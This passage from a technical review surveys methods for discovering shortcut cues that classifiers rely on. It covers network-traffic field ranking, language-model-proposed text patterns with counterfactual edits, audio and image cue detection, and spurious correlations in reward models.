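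Kuturin and colleagues say an explanation should pass with more than one kind of replacement, but they tested the final detector only with blur, so none of the twelve methods has met that standard. A map that met it could still be highlighting the areas where compression traces are strongest, so the test can't distinguish a shortcut from genuine evidence. They also ran no user study, so it is unknown whether the maps would help a marketplace moderator judge a photograph.

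### Shortcuts in encrypted network traffic

Network traffic classifiers identify the application or malware that sent a stream of packets. Encryption hides the contents, but the packet headers still contain fields such as addresses, port numbers and timestamps. People can't tell by looking at one of these values whether it is a reasonable cue.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, developed a procedure called BiasSeeker that looks for suspicious fields in the data without using a classifier. A standard program, tshark, extracts every field it recognises from each packet. BiasSeeker converts the fields to numbers, removes trivial ones, and ranks the rest by adjusted mutual information with the label:

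$$\text{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

Here $I$ measures how much the field $X$ reveals about the label $Y$, $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average of $I$ after random shuffling, and $H$ measures how varied $X$ or $Y$ is. The adjustment matters for fields with many values. Suppose there are four packets, two from each of two applications. A serial number unique to each packet identifies the application perfectly in this sample, so $I$ is 1 bit. But $I$ would still be 1 bit after any shuffling, so the adjusted score is 0. A field with one value for each application scores 1.

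Someone with knowledge of network protocols then has to interpret the highest-ranked fields. Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to 19 public datasets and sorted the suspicious fields into three types:

| Type | Examples | Why a classifier might misuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Addresses, ports, server names | They can reveal how the data were collected or labelled |
| Session values | Sequence numbers, timestamps | Their absolute values can identify a particular connection |
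| Network conditions and housekeeping | Window size, checksum, remaining hops | They have little to do with the application |

Window size is the amount of data a computer will accept at once. To check whether it depends on the network, the researchers compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow, unreliable one. The distributions of window size differed by 2.36 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.06 for packet length. The researchers had to understand what the window size field does to know which comparison to make.

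A field can be legitimate in one task and misleading in another. Wang and colleagues say a server name may be valid for identifying an application but is unreliable for detecting malware, because malware writers can change it. BiasSeeker reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, but they acknowledge that a person still makes the final decision.

A high rank doesn't prove that a classifier uses a field. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) tested this on a widely used collection of encrypted traffic. Their neural network, which had no access to addresses, was 93.6% accurate. When they also hid the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers during testing, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the blank fields were unfamiliar to the network. But a simple classifier that received only the ports and sequence number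 was 93.3% accurate, so those fields were enough for the task.

The original network had relied heavily on the hidden fields, even though other information in the packets was almost as useful. After retraining without those fields, the network reached 91.1%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Someone who compared only the two trained networks could have concluded that the fields hardly mattered.

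Cherepanov and colleagues also warn against splitting such data packet by packet, because packets from one connection can end up in both training and test data. Keeping all of a connection's packets on one side of the split prevents this, but, as with the marketplace products, it wouldn't remove a cue shared by different connections, such as the network conditions under which all of one application's traffic was recorded.

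BiasSeeker doesn't require anyone to name a cue beforehand, but it can rank only the fields that tshark extracts. A similar ranking of file properties in the marketplace collection would have put file format at the top, since it matched the label perfectly. After the researchers converted the synthetic images to WebP, both classes would have had the same format, so it would have scored zero, but traces of their converter remained in the pixels.

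## Language models that propose shortcuts and help test them

BiasSeeker could rank the fields in network packets because a standard program had already extracted them. Sentences don't come with a list of fields, so someone has to think of a pattern such as "contains a negation" before a program can count how often it occurs. *UNMASK* describes a system that uses a language model to propose such patterns, then tests whether a text classifier relies on them.

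### From 625 proposals to ten rules

The main experiment used 5,000 training pairs from MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset. GPT-4o received the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and could return up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it wrote a line of Python that evaluates to true or false for any pair. It returned five patterns for each of the 125 batches, 625 in total.

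One of these patterns was a negation in the hypothesis. Its rule checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "no", "never" and "didn't". The system first removes patterns with nearly identical descriptions. A program then runs each remaining rule on the batch it came from, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the results against the description. If the rule is wrong, GPT-4o rewrites it. The system also merges similar rules that pick out mostly the same pairs.

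The labels come in only at the next stage, which measures how strongly each pattern goes with each label. For the negation rule, the published percentages imply that about 158 of 500 contradictions in the held-out pairs contain a listed word, compared with 139 of 1,000 other pairs. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\text{OR}=\frac{158/342}{139/861}\approx 2.86,$$

where 1 would mean no link. A pattern needs a ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant link in 70% of the pairs, and then again in the other 30%. The system scores the patterns that pass by the strength of the link, how common they are and how well they predict the label, and keeps ten.

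The researchers also ran the system on CivilComments, a collection of online comments with labels for toxicity. The table shows how many patterns remained after each stage, including the tests on two classifiers:

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| Different descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Working rules | 301 | 418 |
| Rules that pick out different examples | 172 | 223 |
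| Selected after the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed for BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed for RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

### Editing the negation out

The system first tests the classifier on pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. If the classifier labels these pairs as contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation, the pattern moves to the next test. All ten MNLI patterns passed this step for both classifiers.

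GPT-4o then edits the pattern out of the text. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that they cannot "because no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". A program reruns the rule to check that the listed words are gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the old label, and the system accepts the edit only if the two labels match. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets the reason and tries again.

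For each accepted edit, the system measures the change in the classifier's probability for the label $y$ that goes with the pattern:

$$\Delta p=p(y\mid \text{edited pair})-p(y\mid \text{original pair}).$$

The pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. Here are five of the ten MNLI patterns:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average fall for BERT | Confirmed for |
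|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

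*UNMASK* takes the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong link in the data. This evidence is weak, because BERT's average fall in that row was almost as large as for negation, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The difference between the classifiers is stronger evidence. On the same edits, RoBERTa's average change was below 3 points for three patterns that affected BERT.

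The nine confirmed patterns are variations on three ideas: shared words, negations and other absolute words, and length. The system usually removes overlapping patterns together. The temple edit removed four at once, so any fall in probability is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The edit also left in "cannot", a negation that isn't on the list of 21 words, so it tests the listed words more than negation itself.

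Edits can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MNLI edits and judged, on a strict reading, that five no longer had the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect classifier's average probability for "contradiction" would fall by about 10 points even if it used no shortcut. The five cases were borderline, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it still matters because the measured falls are between 7 and 15 points. The reviewer accepted 49 of 50 edited comments from CivilComments.

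### Which known cues the system recovered

The recovery of word overlap and negation from MNLI is limited evidence that GPT-4o can discover unfamiliar shortcuts. The instructions to GPT-4o mention word overlap as one example of what a rule can measure. Researchers had also been publishing on MNLI's biases for years, so GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of them.

Other researchers had labelled mentions of eight identity groups in CivilComments, but UNMASK did not use these labels. Its ten patterns included words for six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". It also proposed patterns outside the eight labels, such as frequent use of "you". Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. BERT clearly uses insults, but a person has to decide whether that is a shortcut, because an insult is a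 good reason to call a comment toxic.

The researchers used the ten rules to define groups and retrained the last layer of each classifier on balanced data. With the nine patterns BERT relied on individually, its worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work reached with human group labels. This gain is useful, but it doesn't prove that the patterns were the right ones, because groups based on the single words most associated with toxicity, all of them insults, also raised the accuracy, to 64.8%, without identifying any of the eight groups.

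The researchers used film reviews to check for false alarms. The system selected ten patterns from each of two collections, nearly all of them lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and the system confirmed none as a shortcut. The researchers consider this correct because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. The twenty didn't include genre words such as "horror", which had strongly influenced Kaushik and colleagues' word-based classifier. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring patterns favours obvious sentiment words, so a weaker but less legitimate cue may never reach the editing stage.

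One complete MNLI run cost $9.54 in language model fees, including $6.89 for writing the edits. The researchers repeated the search for patterns with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in about 32 minutes for $3. The model proposed nine of the ten original patterns, but the researchers did not repeat the tests on the classifiers.

### Starting from the words a classifier uses

GPT-4o proposed its patterns without any information about the classifier. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) instead started with the words most important to a trained BERT. It measured importance by attention, the weight BERT gives each word when combining the words of a text, and lowered the scores of rare words.

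They then ran the same classifier on a second collection and subtracted the importance scores. If "Spielberg" scores 0.9 in film reviews and 0.2 in restaurant reviews, the difference is 0.7. "Good" might score 0.95 and 0.9, a difference of 0.05, so it drops down the list. But subtraction also leaves words like "delicious" high on the list, because they are important in only one collection, even though "delicious" is a legitimate sign of a good restaurant. Finally, they replaced each word with similar ones, such as "Spielberg" with "Lee", and kept the word if the classifier's accuracy changed enough. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

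Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows how many of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts:

| Reviews | Important words | After comparing collections | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

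Each step helped, but people still judged two thirds of the words on the final list for films to be legitimate. Their votes also don't measure how much the classifier depended on the remaining third. Hiding the confirmed shortcuts during training changed accuracy on other kinds of reviews by between −0.2 and +1.4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues had a better-defined shortcut to look for in a set of biographies of surgeons and physicians, where other researchers had deliberately linked gender to occupation. Their method placed 9 of the 12 known gender words in its top 50.

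Comparing collections exposes a shortcut only if the second collection lacks the cue. SNLI and MNLI were both built by giving crowd workers similar instructions, so comparing them could make negation look legitimate. The method also scored single words, which can't express cues such as the overlap between two sentences, as UNMASK's rules can.

### How recurring sounds become named concepts

In the audio study described earlier, Bolaños and colleagues also started from a trained classifier. Their program divides a clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simpler model that predicts the output based on which pieces were audible. This model gives each piece an importance score, and the program silences all but the top 10%.

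Six audio-language models describe what is left, and a text model condenses each model's descriptions into a list of five concepts for each class. The text model is told to merge synonyms and keep only sounds that recur within the class and don't characterise other classes. Different descriptions of people laughing can thus become one concept, "laughter", which appeared in five of the six lists for applause.

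The rule that at least three lists must support a concept is meant to remove sounds that a single model has hallucinated, but it also removed wind, which was a correct answer. Of the four planted sounds that had become shortcuts, wind was the only one that the system didn't clearly name. Only one of the six audio models identified it, so the final list for birds contained "bird chirping" and the vague "continuous sound".

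The researchers report no false alarms for models without shortcuts, but they counted a clean model's list as correct if it included the target sound, whatever else it contained. So "beep" and "explosion" didn't count against the clean model's list for applause.

### Testing candidate cues by editing images

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studied what happens when the list of candidate cues is incomplete or the program that checks the edits makes mistakes. The paper's system, PEEL, applies each type of edit to images and compares how far the classifier's score moves with how far it moves under edits that shouldn't matter, such as mirroring the image. If an edit moves the score significantly more, PEEL audits a sample of the edited images to check that the labels still apply. It then retrains the classifier on edited images and repeats the search.

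Measuring the score matters because a model that uses several shortcuts may give the same answer when one is removed. In an experiment with eight planted cues, a test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight cues. Probabilities can also understate how much a model relies on a word. If removing a word lowers a classifier's log odds from 8 to 6, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%. *UNMASK* measured probabilities, so its result on film reviews could mean that the remaining words were enough for a confident prediction, rather than that BERT ignored the removed words.

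#### Fixing one shortcut can expose another

In Alavi's simplified model, each feature adds to the score for the correct label if it agrees with that label and subtracts if it doesn't. Suppose the bird contributes 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3. Training on images with random backgrounds reduces the background's contribution to zero. The prediction is right if the total is positive:

| Misleading cue | Original model | Background edited in training | Both cues edited in training |
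|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Background | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Watermark | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Editing only the background makes the model get the third row wrong, because the background had been offsetting the misleading watermark. The lowest total still improves, from −5 to −1.

The same happened, less drastically, in a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks. After training with edited backgrounds, accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Editing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A developer who had found only the background cue would therefore have a model that was better overall but relied more visibly on the watermark.

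#### What wrongly accepted edits do

To simulate mistakes by the checker, Alavi pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the old label. The watermark in such an image still matches the label but the bird doesn't, so training on it teaches the classifier to rely on the watermark. When 5% of the edits had this error and the training covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Training that covered both the background and the watermark tolerated more errors, because it left the classifier no shortcut to rely on.

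PEEL's audit rejected the swapped birds because all 50 in its sample were wrong. It used the known composition of the images. When that information isn't available, a language or vision model has to do the checking, and it can also make mistakes.

#### Proposing cues from mistakes

In a version called MD-PEEL, a vision-language model describes images the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and others it gets right with high confidence. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of descriptions into hypotheses, such as "forest background". The system then chooses a matching edit from a library of exact edits made for the benchmark, or generates one with an image editor. The table compares worst-group accuracy, and its last column gives results for a method that uses human group labels. UrbanCars has two planted cues, the background and an object beside the car.

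| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |

The exact edits worked very well, but their library already contained "replace the background" and "remove the watermark", so the system was given much of the answer in advance. The generated edits are a fairer test of discovery, but they often failed to change the cue, and only 14–43% of the accepted ones changed the background to the other type. In CelebA the system identified gender, but in one run the audit rejected the gender edit and left only "beard" and an irrelevant hypothesis. In the other two runs it left no edits.

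The number of false alarms depended on which harmless edits the system used for comparison. When it used mirroring, cropping and colour changes, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. Using placebos as the comparison reduced the false alarms to zero, but Alavi introduced that comparison after seeing the problem.

The approach was less useful for text. In an experiment on MNLI, searching the classifier's mistakes found only stylistic features. Training on all twelve available kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.8% when the system chose among them and 59.0% with ordinary training.

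### Whether these systems find unknown shortcuts

Language models can name a cue that their user hasn't thought of, as UNMASK did with the frequent use of "you". But someone still has to define the task because, as Alavi proves, the data alone can't determine which feature is the shortcut. For a waterbird on land, sorting by bird and sorting by habitat require opposite answers, so no classifier can be right for both tasks. UNMASK's users supply this judgement in their instructions to GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers for it.

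The cue must also be common enough for the proposing model to detect. UNMASK instructs the model to look for patterns that occur in at least a few of the 40 texts in a batch. If "a few" means three, a cue in 5% of the texts would qualify in about 40 of the 125 batches, but a cue in 1% would qualify in only about one.

Finally, the model has to be able to perceive and describe the cue. *UNMASK* acknowledges that its rules can't capture topic or style. A vision-language model might mention a copyright tag when captioning the tagged horse pictures, but it is unlikely to describe the compression traces that misled the detector of AI-generated images. Most of the audio models failed to name the wind in the recordings they were given.

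People also have to check the edits and investigate vague concepts. If a system finds nothing, they have to decide whether that is reassuring. UNMASK tried 95 patterns on one set of answers to instructions and found no significant link, but could not determine whether the set had no cues or only cues that the rules couldn't express.

### Reward models and large language models

That set of answers came from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers and often guide its training. *UNMASK* compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. Answers of more than 300 words were more common among the rejected answers in one part of the benchmark, and apologetic refusals were more common among the preferred answers in the safety part. In another part, names of Harry Potter houses were more common in preferred answers. Few people would have thought to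 check for that correlation, which probably reflects the topic of particular questions. *UNMASK* tested no reward model, so these are correlations in the benchmark, not shortcuts that a model has been shown to use. It did test two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but they are far smaller than current language models.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested language models using pairs of prompts that differed only in demographic information irrelevant to the request. Standard reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but also increased the differences between paired answers, partly because the reward model's scores also depended on the demographic cues. Tests with fixed answer options missed some failures that appeared in open-ended responses. The researchers chose the cues beforehand, so the study tested for known shortcuts.

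*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to automatic discovery in a reward model. It generated possible explanations for the scores that RM-Mistral-7B gave to 50 pairs of responses, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and combined those that remained into six potential biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. Fine-tuning on data built to counter such biases made three reward models more robust. This suggests that the explanations were useful, but, as with the insults in CivilComments, a model can improve after retraining even if the system missed the cue that mattered most.
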